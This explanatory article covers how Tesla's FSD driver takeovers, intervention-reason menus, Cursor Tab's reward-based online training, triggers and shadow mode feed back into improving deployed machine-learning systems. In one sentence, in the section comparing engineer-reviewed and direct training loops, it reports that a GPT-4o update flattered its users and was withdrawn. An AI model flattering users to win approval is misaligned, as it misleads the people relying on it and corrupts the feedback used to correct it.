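# How driver interventions and user reports are used to improve deployed machine-learning systems

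## Deployed fleets and the feedback loop

Many consumer products now use machine learning, so their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A developer can test such a system before selling it, but it will still fail in situations that nobody thought to test, and customers are often the first to encounter those situations. Companies therefore collect data from customers' use. When a driver takes the wheel from a car that is steering itself, or a programmer ignores a line of code that an editor has suggested, the company can record the event and use it to build the next version. A system's deployed fleet is all the copies that customers use and that can send data back to the developer, whether in cars, apps or devices.

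One example is Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Suppose a Tesla using FSD starts a left turn across the path of an oncoming van. The driver brakes, which switches FSD off, and a touchscreen message asks why she intervened. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026), since an update in late April 2026 the message has stayed up until the driver picks one of four reasons (Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical) or records a voice note. In this case, the driver picks Critical.

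The episode has lasted a few seconds. Before it can change how other Teslas turn left, it has to pass through a loop of seven steps:

1. Deploy. Tesla has already put this version of FSD into customers' cars. New versions arrive over the air, i.e. the car downloads them, much as a phone updates its apps.
2. Observe. The car registers that the brake pedal ended automated control, and the driver adds her reason. The cameras were running anyway, because FSD drives by them.
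3. Select. A car films far more than any company could usefully keep, so a rule or small model (a trigger) decides which moments the car uploads. Developers can also look for failures that no driver reacted to, e.g. by running a model in shadow mode, where it makes decisions without acting on them.
4. Label. The recording shows what happened at the turn. It does not show what ought to have happened. A label is the information that goes with a recorded example and tells the training process what was right or wrong in it: here, perhaps, that the car should have waited, or where the van was and how fast it was moving. "Critical" is the beginning of a label, and a thin one.
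5. Retrain. Engineers add the clip to the training data, together with many others like it, and train a new version. One clip on its own changes very little.
6. Test. The developer tries the new version on recorded or simulated left turns, and on a great deal else, since a change that cures one failure can cause another or bring back an old one. Engineers call such a setback a regression.
7. Release. The new version goes out to the fleet, often to a small group of cars first. Whether drivers still brake at turns like this one is then the next thing to observe.

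Drivers cannot tell how far their own takeovers get in this process. Electrek describes the four reasons as a way for Tesla to get a cleaner training signal, but this is the site's interpretation, not a company statement. Its editor, Fred Lambert, has reported particular intersections to Tesla for years and has seen the software handle some of them better after later updates. His reports may have contributed, but general improvements to the software could also explain the change.

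### Customers as supervisors

FSD produces this kind of evidence because it is a Level 2 system. The car industry sorts automated driving into levels, from 0 for none to 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere. InsideEVs' *What Tesla Autopilot And Full-Self Driving Can And Can't Do* explains that a Level 2 car controls steering and speed at the same time while a human watches the road and stays ready to act. The driver remains responsible even while the software steers and brakes. TechSpot contrasts FSD with Waymo, whose Level 4 cars carry passengers within mapped areas with no human driver.

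Tesla tells owners in the manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, "You are driving Model S at all times". A cabin camera checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If a driver ignores repeated warnings, FSD turns itself off for the rest of the trip and records a "strikeout"; five strikeouts suspend the feature for a week. Tesla adds in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to stop paying attention.

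Taking over, by contrast, carries no penalty. Tesla states that it expects drivers to disengage the system and does not count this as improper use. If braking counted towards a suspension, drivers would have a reason to let the car carry on in doubtful cases, and the company would lose data on the cases it most needs to see.

Developers of automated cars have usually hired test drivers to watch the software and step in when it goes wrong. FSD subscribers in the United States do much the same work while paying $99 a month. In Electrek, Lambert argues that paying customers should not have to serve as unpaid quality testers with no clean way to dismiss the question on the screen, though he considers the feedback valuable to Tesla and to the technology. Drivers would have to supervise the car even if Tesla discarded every recording, because the car is not safe without supervision.

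Driver interventions also come from amateurs. According to its manual, Tesla requires owners to watch a tutorial video and pass a short quiz before using FSD, and recommends that they practise switching it off away from other road users. Nobody trains them to judge a left turn by a common standard, so a nervous driver and a patient one will brake at different moments in the same traffic, even though both are following Tesla's instructions.

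### Interventions, takeovers, disengagements and reports

Writers often use the following words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about how well these systems perform.

An intervention is any user action that overrides, corrects or stops the system while it is working. It does not have to end automated control. For example, if FSD waits too long at a stop sign, the driver can press the accelerator lightly to move it along, as Tesla suggests, and FSD stays on. Stopping a chatbot halfway through an answer is also an intervention.

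A takeover is an intervention in which the driver ends automated control and drives. A Tesla driver can take over by turning the steering wheel with some force, pressing the right scroll button on the wheel, or braking, as the driver did for the van.

A disengagement is the end of automated control, whether the driver or the system ends it. Every takeover causes one, but FSD can also disengage by itself, for instance when something blocks a camera. A chime then sounds, and the driver has to steer immediately. FSD also disengages when the driver shifts out of Drive or unbuckles the seat belt, which may only mean that the trip is over. A count of disengagements can therefore mix takeovers by alarmed drivers, faults the car detected and ordinary ends of trips.

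A user report is a deliberate message about a failure, such as a voice note or a menu choice. Reports and interventions can each occur without the other. A person who reads a chatbot's full answer, finds it wrong and presses the thumbs-down has made a report without intervening. Before the April 2026 change, a Tesla driver could intervene without making a report by ignoring the on-screen question, which disappeared after a few seconds, according to Electrek.

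In the left turn, pressing the brake was both an intervention and a takeover, FSD's switching off was a disengagement, and the tap on Critical was a report. Many people would also call the braking a critical intervention, one that somebody judges necessary to prevent a crash or other serious harm. Companies and independent trackers use different criteria for what counts as critical.

### Training on examples and training on a reward

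Once a company has such records, it can use them to train a model in two main ways.

The older and more familiar way is to train on labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model should have given. For instance, the input might be a few seconds of video from a car's cameras, and the label the path that a good driver took. The training program runs the model on the input, measures the difference between its output and the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, of which there may be billions, to reduce that error. After many repetitions, the model gives answers close to the labels, and it may also do well on inputs that were not in the training data. This method needs a right answer for each example, but a brake press shows only that a driver disliked what the car was doing or was about to do.

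Training on a reward, or reinforcement learning, does without the right answer. The model tries something, a number comes back that scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less so. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simple case from the code editor Cursor, whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Say the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 to one that the programmer rejects, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

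0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is better than nothing exactly when *p* is above 25%. A model that training pushes towards more reward will therefore learn to keep quiet when its chances are poor. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also takes account of the length of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code, but it works on this principle. At no point does anyone tell the model which edit would have been correct.

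### Loops through engineers and loops through the training objective

In the left-turn example above, engineers are part of the feedback loop. They review the failures that come in and decide which ones matter and what to change. They may collect more examples of left turns, correct a faulty label or rewrite ordinary code. The brake press flags a moment for them to review, but it isn't used directly in training. An engineer may find nothing wrong with the system if, for example, the driver braked to read a for-sale sign outside a house.

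Cursor Tab uses programmers' responses to its suggestions directly in its training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. When a programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or rejects it by continuing to type, that choice becomes part of the reward without an engineer having to inspect the suggestion first. Cursor sends new versions of the model to users frequently throughout the day and trains on their responses. Jain calls this unusual, and writes that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model every few months.

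Engineers still make decisions in this second kind of loop, but they make most of them in advance. Somebody at Cursor chose to count an acceptance as a success. If programmers accept a line that looks right and find a fault in it a week later, the line still counts as a success under a reward that depends only on acceptance, until a person notices the problem and changes the reward. In a loop that runs through engineers, someone at least has a chance to catch such mistakes case by case.

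However, Jain put Tab's traffic at more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and no staff could read even a small fraction of them. A direct loop can use evidence that is too plentiful, and often too trivial, for engineers to review. It also avoids a weakness of the slower loop, in which a failure that engineers don't select, or think unimportant, may never be used to train the model, however often users meet it. But with a direct loop, the model also learns the faults in the signal. The best-known example is a GPT-4o update that flattered its users, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

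Some designs fall in between. Jain relates that in 2022 Parth Thakkar examined GitHub Copilot, a rival code assistant, and found a small separate model that scored each situation on 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. When the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jain guesses that this filter had learned to predict the chance of acceptance. If that is right, users' choices trained the filter directly but did not, by this route, alter the model that wrote the code. A single company can also run both loops side by side, so it is more useful to classify each signal than each firm, according to whether a person has to look at the signal before it can change the model.

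Tesla FSD, Cursor and ChatGPT together show most of these arrangements, at very different scales. FSD had 1.75 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% from a year earlier, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l’utile crolla del 43%* (2026) gives 1.74 million and explains that the count includes monthly plans and one-off purchases but excludes free trials.

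Cursor began as an editor that completed the next few lines of code and now also offers agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) reports that it had more than 1 million daily users in the spring of 2026. The rocket company SpaceX has owned Cursor since August, according to Cursor (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had over 1.2 billion weekly users in early December, of whom more than 100 million pay.

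These totals don't show how the three products rank as sources of feedback, because they count subscriptions in one case and daily or weekly users in the others. A user of one product may also send back far more than a user of another. Cursor Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, while a driver with FSD on an empty motorway may go all day without touching the brake.

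## What a driver's takeover or report tells the developer

When a driver brakes, the car can record the video, the pedal positions and the time to a fraction of a second, but not why she braked. A takeover is therefore best treated as a noisy measurement. It can give the developer evidence that something went wrong, of roughly when it happened, and of what the driver did instead. Some kinds of takeover give more reliable evidence than others.

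### Whether anything was wrong

Drivers sometimes take over when the system has made no mistake. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) gives an example. Its writer sometimes backs into a parking space to charge the car. At the time, FSD did not let drivers choose which way round to park, so the writer took over and usually gave "Preference" as the reason. Tesla received what the writer calls a false positive, a record of dissatisfaction from a driver who had no complaint about the driving.

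Planned manoeuvres like this one can make up most of a dataset. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, gathered 16,446 clips from 364 drivers whose cars carried openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can also record while the car's factory system is in control. The factory system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips. About 60% of the clips show a turn, a lane change, or a stop for a traffic light or sign. Many of these systems cannot do such things, so the driver has to. FSD turns corners and stops at lights by itself, and its share of planned takeovers ought to be lower. (Wang and Zhou call every switch from automated to manual control a takeover. Some of their events are disengagements that the system itself may have started.)

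Video alone seldom settles why a driver stepped in, so Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, had drivers explain themselves. Participants recruited from within Porsche commuted for a week in cars with a Level 1 function, which controlled speed and left the steering to them. After each intervention they described aloud what they had done, in what situation, for what reason and what they had wanted instead. The usable recordings came from 17 people and held 3,335 interventions, one for every 1.7 minutes of driving. With each driver weighted equally, the reasons fell out as follows:

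| Reason for the intervention | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference, e.g. a faster curve | 53.7% |
| A situation outside the system's design, e.g. a red light | 27.7% |
| Wrong map or sensor information | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Unknown | 2.3% |
| Other | 1.4% |

About one intervention in eight involved a fault in the narrow sense. The preferences still mattered to the drivers. Those who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the system (rank correlation −0.60), though the sample was only 17 people. Interventions in situations the system was never meant to handle had no significant relation to satisfaction, perhaps because, as Schwager and colleagues suggest, drivers forgave the system for those.

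A nervous driver's takeover is harder to classify, because once the driver has braked, nobody can observe what the car would have done. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta and sorted the reasons they gave for disengagements into 35 kinds. Expecting the system to fail was among the most common, and Nordhoff notes that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. One driver recalled a passenger saying that the car would have made the turn after all, "but it looked scary". Another switched FSD off before a corner where a woman was standing with her dog, to avoid being seen making a stupid turn.

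Tesla's manual lets drivers override FSD whenever they are uncomfortable or uncertain, so these drivers did nothing wrong. Their takeovers are fair evidence of their comfort and trust, but they don't reliably indicate danger. A developer who treats every takeover as a near-crash will make the car overly cautious.

Drivers also switch the system off by accident. Some of Nordhoff's interviewees did so by resting a hand too firmly on the wheel when it suddenly jerked. According to Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026), since version 14.3.9 in September 2026, FSD can switch itself back on if the car classifies the disengagement as accidental. Tesla must therefore have an automatic way to guess the driver's intent, at least for this type of takeover.

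### When it went wrong

The car's log accurately records when the driver brakes or steers, but it doesn't record when the system made the mistake. In Wang and Zhou's clips, the driver began to brake or steer before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action. The median gap between the driver's action and the switch-off was 0.08 seconds, which is negligible for most purposes. The delay between the mistake and the driver's reaction is longer.

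Suppose a car moves into a bus lane and the driver takes over two seconds later. A clip that began one second before the takeover would show the car holding a steady course in the bus lane, but not its move into that lane. If a training program marked that second as bad driving, it would penalise the lane-keeping, which was fine. The developer needs enough earlier video to find the mistake. Wang and Zhou's clips cover the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the switch to manual control.

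When a driver takes over because they expect a failure, searching backwards through the recording may turn up no error. The driver who was thinking of the woman with the dog took over before the turn, so the recording doesn't show the system making it. The developer does learn which corner the driver distrusted, which is useful if many drivers distrust the same one.

The danger often continues to grow after a takeover, so a clip that stops there can miss the most dangerous moment. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing it. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. Where drivers braked, average time to collision reached its minimum about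 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

### What the driver did instead

After a takeover the car keeps recording, so the developer gets a demonstration of how a person handled the situation. Wang and Zhou's results suggest that these demonstrations are fairly regular, at least when drivers follow another vehicle. They fitted a simple law to 822 such cases. Leaving out a short delay, it gives the driver's braking, in metres per second squared, as

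3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^−0.22 × *L*,

where *v* is the car's speed, *s* the gap, and *L* the "looming", i.e. closing speed divided by gap. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a gap of 30 metres that shrinks by 5 metres every second, it predicts braking of about 2.3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. The researchers tested the law on drivers whose data they had left out of the fit. Given the actual movement of the vehicle ahead, the typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres.

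They then applied the law to the time before the takeover, to estimate how a human would have driven the previous second from the same position. Each 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded this estimate went with about 20% higher odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second. So these drivers were, on the whole, reacting to something in the car's behaviour. But adding this excess improved the prediction of disengagements only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

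A driver can demonstrate a manoeuvre well without showing what the car should have done differently. A driver who brakes hard for a van in the middle of a left turn shows how to get out of trouble, but by then she has no chance to show that the car should have waited at the line. A driver who backs into a parking space gives a complete demonstration of a manoeuvre that FSD had never been asked to perform. And if a nervous driver stops for a cyclist who was no threat, the record contains a needless stop.

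Sometimes the driver makes a worse choice than the car, or at least an illegal one. The most common preference in the Porsche study was for a different speed on a straight road, and in 64% of those interventions the driver used the lever to raise the set speed, mostly to slightly above the limit. The drivers also differed from one another. Six of the 17 accounted for more than 80% of the times a driver delayed the car's braking for a lower speed limit. If Porsche treated those corrections as right for everyone, most of its customers would get a car that brakes later than they like.

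### Corrections that leave automation on

A developer who counts only takeovers will miss many driver interventions. For example, a driver can make Tesla's FSD go faster by lightly tapping the accelerator, which Tesla does not list among the ways to switch FSD off.

An accelerator tap is in some ways easier to interpret than a takeover. It shows that the driver wants the car to go, or go faster, and because FSD stays on, the developer can see what the system does next. But intervention data can easily leave taps out. Wang and Zhou excluded the accelerator when they timed drivers' first actions, because pressing it overrides some systems and switches others off. Schwager and colleagues counted a tap as an intervention. This difference alone could give two studies of the same drivers quite different intervention totals.

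In FSD v15, pressing the accelerator can change how the car behaves later without an engineer reviewing the event or anyone retraining the model. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the software can slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster driving profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there. It is a sensible guess that two presses show a lasting preference, but the driver might have pressed both times for another reason, such as a lorry close behind. If the guess is wrong, little harm is done because the owner can delete the saved location.

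### How Tesla has asked drivers for a reason

Tesla's oldest reporting tool for FSD testers was a "Video Record" button at the top of the touchscreen, which did not ask for a reason. According to release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2022.44.30.5 (FSD 10.69.25.1)*, pressing it sent Tesla's engineers a short clip from the external cameras, linked to the car's identification number. Drivers could not view the clip. They could press the button without taking over, so they could also report faults they had noticed but not stepped in to correct.

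In *Engineers Responding to FSD Reports*, a thread on an owners' forum, one poster watched a video of a driver pressing the report button and wondered how an engineer could tell what she was objecting to. Tesla began to withdraw the button in the autumn of 2022. Teslarati quotes a 29 October post by the Tesla hacker known as green, who had noticed that manual reports no longer worked. It also quotes a 21 November post by the tracking service Teslascope, which said that new testers did not get the button and existing testers were gradually losing it because there were now more than 100,000 testers.

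Tesla added voice notes in 2023 with FSD Beta 11.3. Cihak's *FSD Beta v11* describes a small card that appeared after a disengagement and asked "What Happened?" The driver could press a steering-wheel button and talk for up to ten seconds while keeping both hands on the wheel. That was long enough to explain, for example, that the car "was about to turn into the bus lane". Tesla promised that the message would be anonymous. Engineers need such notes in a searchable form, and Cihak assumed that Tesla would transcribe them automatically because nobody could listen to them all.

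The menu of late April 2026 put fixed categories beside the voice note. They changed several times:

| Date | Reasons on offer | Could the driver ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | Preference, Comfort, Critical, Other | No |
| A few days later | "Navigation" in place of "Other" | No |
| About 1 May 2026 | Navigation, Preference, Discomfort, Critical | No, but the answer could wait |
| Last version before v15 | Parking, Navigation, Critical, Other | No |
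| November 2026 (v15) | No menu | – |

Tesla made the early revisions to the intervention screen after complaints. Owners had no good way to report a wrong route, so Tesla added a "Navigation" option. The first two designs also blocked other on-screen controls, including navigation, climate and the drive selector, according to Electrek. The third was smaller, and Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* quotes a tester who liked being able to answer it when he was ready, though he still could not swipe it away.

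The more serious complaint was that the question distracted drivers, because it appeared right after the disengagement, when they might be dealing with an emergency. Wang and Zhou's finding that the danger tends to peak about a second after the switch supports this complaint, although their cars did not show Tesla's menu. Drivers also told Electrek's editor that when none of the reasons fitted, they tapped one at random to clear the screen. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners were so annoyed that they answered "Critical" every time, which is worse for the data.

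The menu was gone when v15 reached a first wave of cars in November 2026, with wide release planned for December. Tesla's reason is not known. The company may have given in to the complaints, or it may no longer need the answers. Teslarati mentions both possibilities without choosing between them.

Because the menu options changed, the seven months of answers do not form one series. Someone who backed into a parking space would probably have tapped "Preference" in May and "Parking" in the autumn. A rise in "Other" after "Preference" was removed would not be evidence of a change in how the cars drove. "Critical" stayed on the menu through every revision, but each driver had to decide what it meant. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention, even though the company claims to have made them much rarer.

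### What random answers do to a label

A few careless answers can make a rare category unreliable. The numbers below are illustrative, since Tesla has published none for the menu.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 takeovers are critical, and drivers tag 45 of those correctly. In the other 950, one driver in five taps one of the four options at random to dismiss the question, and the rest answer truthfully. About 48 of the 190 random taps will land on "Critical". Tesla then has about 93 critical tags, and just under half of them are right, even though four-fifths of the drivers in non-critical takeovers answered truthfully.

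The share of tags that are right is called the precision. If *c* is the share of takeovers that are critical, *s* the share of those that drivers tag as critical, *r* the share of the remaining drivers who answer at random, and *k* the number of options, then

precision = *cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*r*/*k*).

With *c* = 0.05, *s* = 0.9, *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 4, this comes to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or 49%. For drivers who choose "Critical" every time out of annoyance, *r*/*k* becomes simply *r*. The result is sensitive to all of this, as a few variations show:

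| Case, per 1,000 takeovers | True "Critical" tags | False ones | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| Only one in twenty answers at random | 45 | 12 | 79% |
| One in five always taps "Critical" | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Only 5 takeovers are critical | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

The last row should worry a developer most because it shows what happens as the software improves. Critical takeovers become a smaller share of the total, but careless answers don't decline, so they make up a growing share of the tags.

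They also understate progress. Suppose a new version halves the number of critical takeovers, from 50 to 25 in every 1,000, and drivers behave as before. The count of "Critical" tags falls only from about 93 to about 71. An analyst who trusted the tags would report a 23% reduction when the real reduction was 50%.

A precision of 49% is still good enough for deciding which clips to review. Critical cases were 5% of all takeovers but are about half of the tagged ones. A reviewer who watches the 93 tagged clips will find 45 critical cases. To find as many among clips picked at random from all takeovers, she would have to watch about 900. But if the tags were used as training labels without review, about half of them would be wrong.

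### Forced and optional reports

The argument for requiring an answer is that a missing answer is hard to interpret. When a driver ignored the old, optional question, Tesla could not know whether he had nothing to report or was busy. If 40% of drivers in the example answered an optional question, all of them truthfully, Tesla would get 18 correct critical tags instead of 45, and about 30 serious cases would remain unmarked among the rest.

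None of those 18 tags is false, which is the argument for leaving drivers alone. Electrek's Fred Lambert argues on these grounds for a dismiss button and a reasonable time limit, because people who want to help will still do so and the others will stop adding noise.

Forced reporting assumes that people who would rather not answer will mostly answer truthfully when they have to, and that the question does little harm on the road. Reports of drivers tapping answers at random or out of spite count against the first assumption, though they come from enthusiasts and journalists and nobody has published a rate. Optional reporting assumes that the drivers who answer have had much the same experiences as those who don't, or that the developer can correct for the difference. That is also doubtful, because a driver who has just missed a van may be too shaken to report it or especially eager to. The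 worst failures could therefore be too rare or too common in the reports, and it isn't obvious which is more likely. Neither kind of reporting helps with a failure that the driver never noticed.

In the Porsche study, only 2.3% of interventions, weighted by driver, were classified as unknown. But the participants were employees who had agreed to explain their interventions for a week, and customers can't be expected to report as well. Even with these participants, the researchers discarded the data of 9 of the 26, partly because of poor annotations and partly because of faulty recording equipment.

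The best design is probably an optional question with a way to say that there was no problem, such as a "nothing was wrong" button. That button would have let the driver who backs into parking spaces answer truthfully, along with many others who gave false answers. Drivers found a crude substitute. According to Electrek, double-tapping the microphone button sent an empty voice note and cleared the menu. An empty note was more useful to Tesla than a random answer, because software can detect silence and discard the note.

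Removing the question makes sense if Tesla can work out the reason from the recording, as Teslarati's writer supposes. For some takeovers this should be easy, such as when a car brakes hard and stops a metre from a van. Wang and Zhou's experience with their own clips suggests that it won't always be. When they relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets agreed on 79.4%, or 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had 20 seconds of video and the car's signals for each clip, and they were only identifying the kind of situation, such as a turn, a lane change or ordinary following. Working out why the driver had stepped in would have been harder.

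## Finding, labelling and prioritising failures

A Tesla's eight exterior cameras usually record footage similar to what the company already has, so Tesla has to decide in advance which few seconds are worth uploading.

Choosing clips at random would waste most of the effort. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the training of Tesla's neural networks (models that learn patterns from large numbers of examples), explained at a company presentation that random images mostly show a car going straight along a motorway (transcribed in *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*). A network that learns lane markings from these images will tend to predict straight lanes everywhere, even on a residential street that bends. Engineers can't directly instruct the network to use the painted lines and ignore the trees, so they have to find many images of bends, label them correctly and train it again.

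### The bicycle on the back of a car

Karpathy's main example was a car carrying a bicycle. When he joined Tesla, the network that drew boxes around objects drew two boxes in this case, one for the car and one for the bicycle. Both were right in a sense, but the software that planned the Tesla's path used these boxes, and it would have had to allow for a bicycle that might move separately from the car. Tesla therefore wanted a single box labelled "car".

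The engineers started with a few images of the mistake, too few to train on because training needs examples from many angles and in different light. So they sent a request to the fleet, and cars that encountered something similar uploaded images of it. Labellers drew a single box around each car and its bicycle, the engineers added the images to the training data, and the retrained network learned to treat the pair as one object. Karpathy reported that this fixed the problem but gave no figures.

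He also didn't explain how a car recognises "something similar". *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes one method, which Tesla used for partly hidden stop signs. Engineers trained a model on the examples they already had, sent it to the cars with instructions to send back similar images, and received tens of thousands.

Such a model doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that one image in 20,000 shows a bicycle on a car and that Tesla wants 10,000 examples. Labellers would have to check about 200 million random images to find them. If half the images the model selects show a bicycle on a car, they would only have to check 20,000. But the model is limited by the examples it learned from. If they all showed bicycles on rear racks, it might miss one on a roof.

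### Triggers and shadow mode

Triggers can also find failures that nobody has identified yet, whereas a request to the fleet requires somebody to know what to ask for. Karpathy said in 2019 that a car could be triggered to upload a clip when the network was uncertain or when the driver intervened. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes other triggers that don't depend on the driver, such as a mismatch between what two cameras detect, or between a camera and the radar. Others detect situations that engineers expect to be difficult, including tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top.

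If the clips show that the network is bad at, say, finding lane lines in tunnels, the engineers add the images it failed on to a permanent test set, so they can check whether later versions are better. Then they collect more images of tunnels from the fleet.

Shadow mode is used to find cases where a network's predictions disagree with what happens on the road. Tesla used it on a network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. To get training examples, the company had its cars upload video whenever another vehicle moved into their lane. Since the end of each clip showed that the vehicle had moved over, software could go back to an earlier moment and label it, for example, "will cut in after 1.3 seconds". This gave Tesla about half a million labelled images without manual annotation.

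Tesla then ran the trained network in shadow mode in customers' cars, which compared its predictions with what happened next. The cars uploaded data when the network predicted a cut-in but the vehicle only drifted towards the line, or when a vehicle cut in without the network predicting it. Tesla retrained the network on these errors, repeated the process several times, and let the network influence the driving once the error rates were acceptable.

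The method works so well here because a prediction about another car can be checked against what that car does a second or two later, whereas a decision about how to drive often has no right answer. Touretzky (2022), in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, describes a case in which a person driving a Tesla came to a car stopped at the entrance to an intersection. Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was running in the background without controlling the Tesla, and would have slowed down and yielded. The driver saw that the other car was empty and drove past. According to 42HOW's *Robots, self driving technology and supercomputing centers* (2022), Tesla collected 14,000 similar videos, some from the fleet and some from simulation, and added them to its training data.

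In that case the driver was right. But an impatient driver who speeds past a car that is about to pull out also disagrees with the software, and the record looks much the same. A person or another model has to determine whether the driver or the software behaved better. Shadow mode also misses mistakes that the driver and the software both make.

### Tesla's figures for 2021

The fullest set of numbers for this process is more than five years old and describes a system that Tesla has since replaced. In June 2021 Karpathy gave a talk about how Tesla had removed the radar from its new cars and trained a network to judge distance and speed from the cameras alone. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* lists what that took:

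| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Triggers that engineers had written by hand | 221 |
| Rounds of shadow mode | 7 |
| Ten-second video clips | 1 million |
| Labelled objects | 6 billion |
| Size of the dataset | 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) |

A million ten-second clips come to about 2,800 hours of video, an average of ten seconds for each of the roughly one million cars then in Tesla's fleet. The triggers took four months to develop, according to TechTalks. In each round of shadow mode, Tesla compared the new network with the old one, with the radar and with what the driver did.

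The dataset has about 6,000 labelled objects per clip, far too many for people to label by hand, so Tesla had a larger network do most of the labelling after the clips had arrived. This network was too slow to run in a car, but it could use the frames before and after any given moment. If a cloud of snow hid a lorry for a second, for example, it could work out where the lorry must have been. People then checked and corrected the results, though Karpathy didn't say how much correcting they had to do. Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* describes a related way to speed up human labelling, in which a person marks a car in one frame and software can then make a good guess at its position in the next.

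When someone in the audience asked whether Tesla could also automate the writing of triggers, Karpathy was doubtful. He replied that general triggers don't match the ways the network really fails, and that a person has to realise that going into a tunnel might be a problem.

### After the switch to a single network

Tesla now uses one large network that turns camera video and a few other inputs, such as the car's speed, into steering and acceleration. Previously, one network drew boxes around objects and separate software planned around them. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, explained the change in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025). He argued that nobody could write good rules for the choices involved, such as how much risk to take in the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

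Tesla's methods for finding clips have changed less than its network. Elluswamy listed explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what then happened. Tesla uses these to reduce what he called "500 years of driving", more than the company could store, to a set that covers the whole range. Many of his examples of rare events came from cars that people were driving themselves, so Tesla can learn even from drivers who never switch FSD on and therefore never intervene.

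The labels have changed more. In the old system, the bicycle on the car produced a wrong box, which a labeller could correct. In the new one, the mistake might appear only as unnecessary braking, and the training data would need examples of cars driving sensibly behind a car with a bicycle on it. Finding out why the car braked is also harder. According to Elluswamy, engineers can still get other outputs from the network, including the positions of objects and an explanation in plain language, and use these to look for the fault. But the explanation comes from the same model that made the mistake, and he gave no evidence of how often such explanations are correct.

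Tesla has also changed how it checks old failures. Replaying recorded video is enough to test a network that only draws boxes around objects, because the boxes don't affect what the cameras see next. When a network drives the car, the recording no longer matches the car's position once the new version steers differently from the old one. Tesla therefore uses a second network to generate video of what all eight cameras would see next, given the past scene and the car's action.

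Elluswamy showed a failure from about a year earlier, in which the car had passed a little too close to a pedestrian. In the replay, a newer version of the software began to move over as soon as the pedestrian came out from behind a parked car. Engineers can also alter such scenes, for example by making a vehicle that had kept to its lane cut across the Tesla's path. He warned that clips for testing must be chosen as carefully as clips for training, because a random sample would again be mostly uneventful motorway driving.

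In 2019 Karpathy doubted that a simulator could reproduce how people and cars react to one another. A simulator that learns from fleet video may do this better than one built by hand, but it can still be wrong. If a simulated pedestrian stops where a real one would have kept walking, a bad version will pass the test. Elluswamy gave no figures on how well simulator results match results on the road.

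### What Tesla's labellers do

Tesla still employs people to watch the clips. In 2016 it was paying for about 400 workers in Nairobi through an outside organisation, Samasource, but it later moved the work in-house because it was unhappy with the quality. One former employee recalled fire hydrants labelled "pedestrian". By August 2021 Tesla had more than 1,000 people doing this work in-house.

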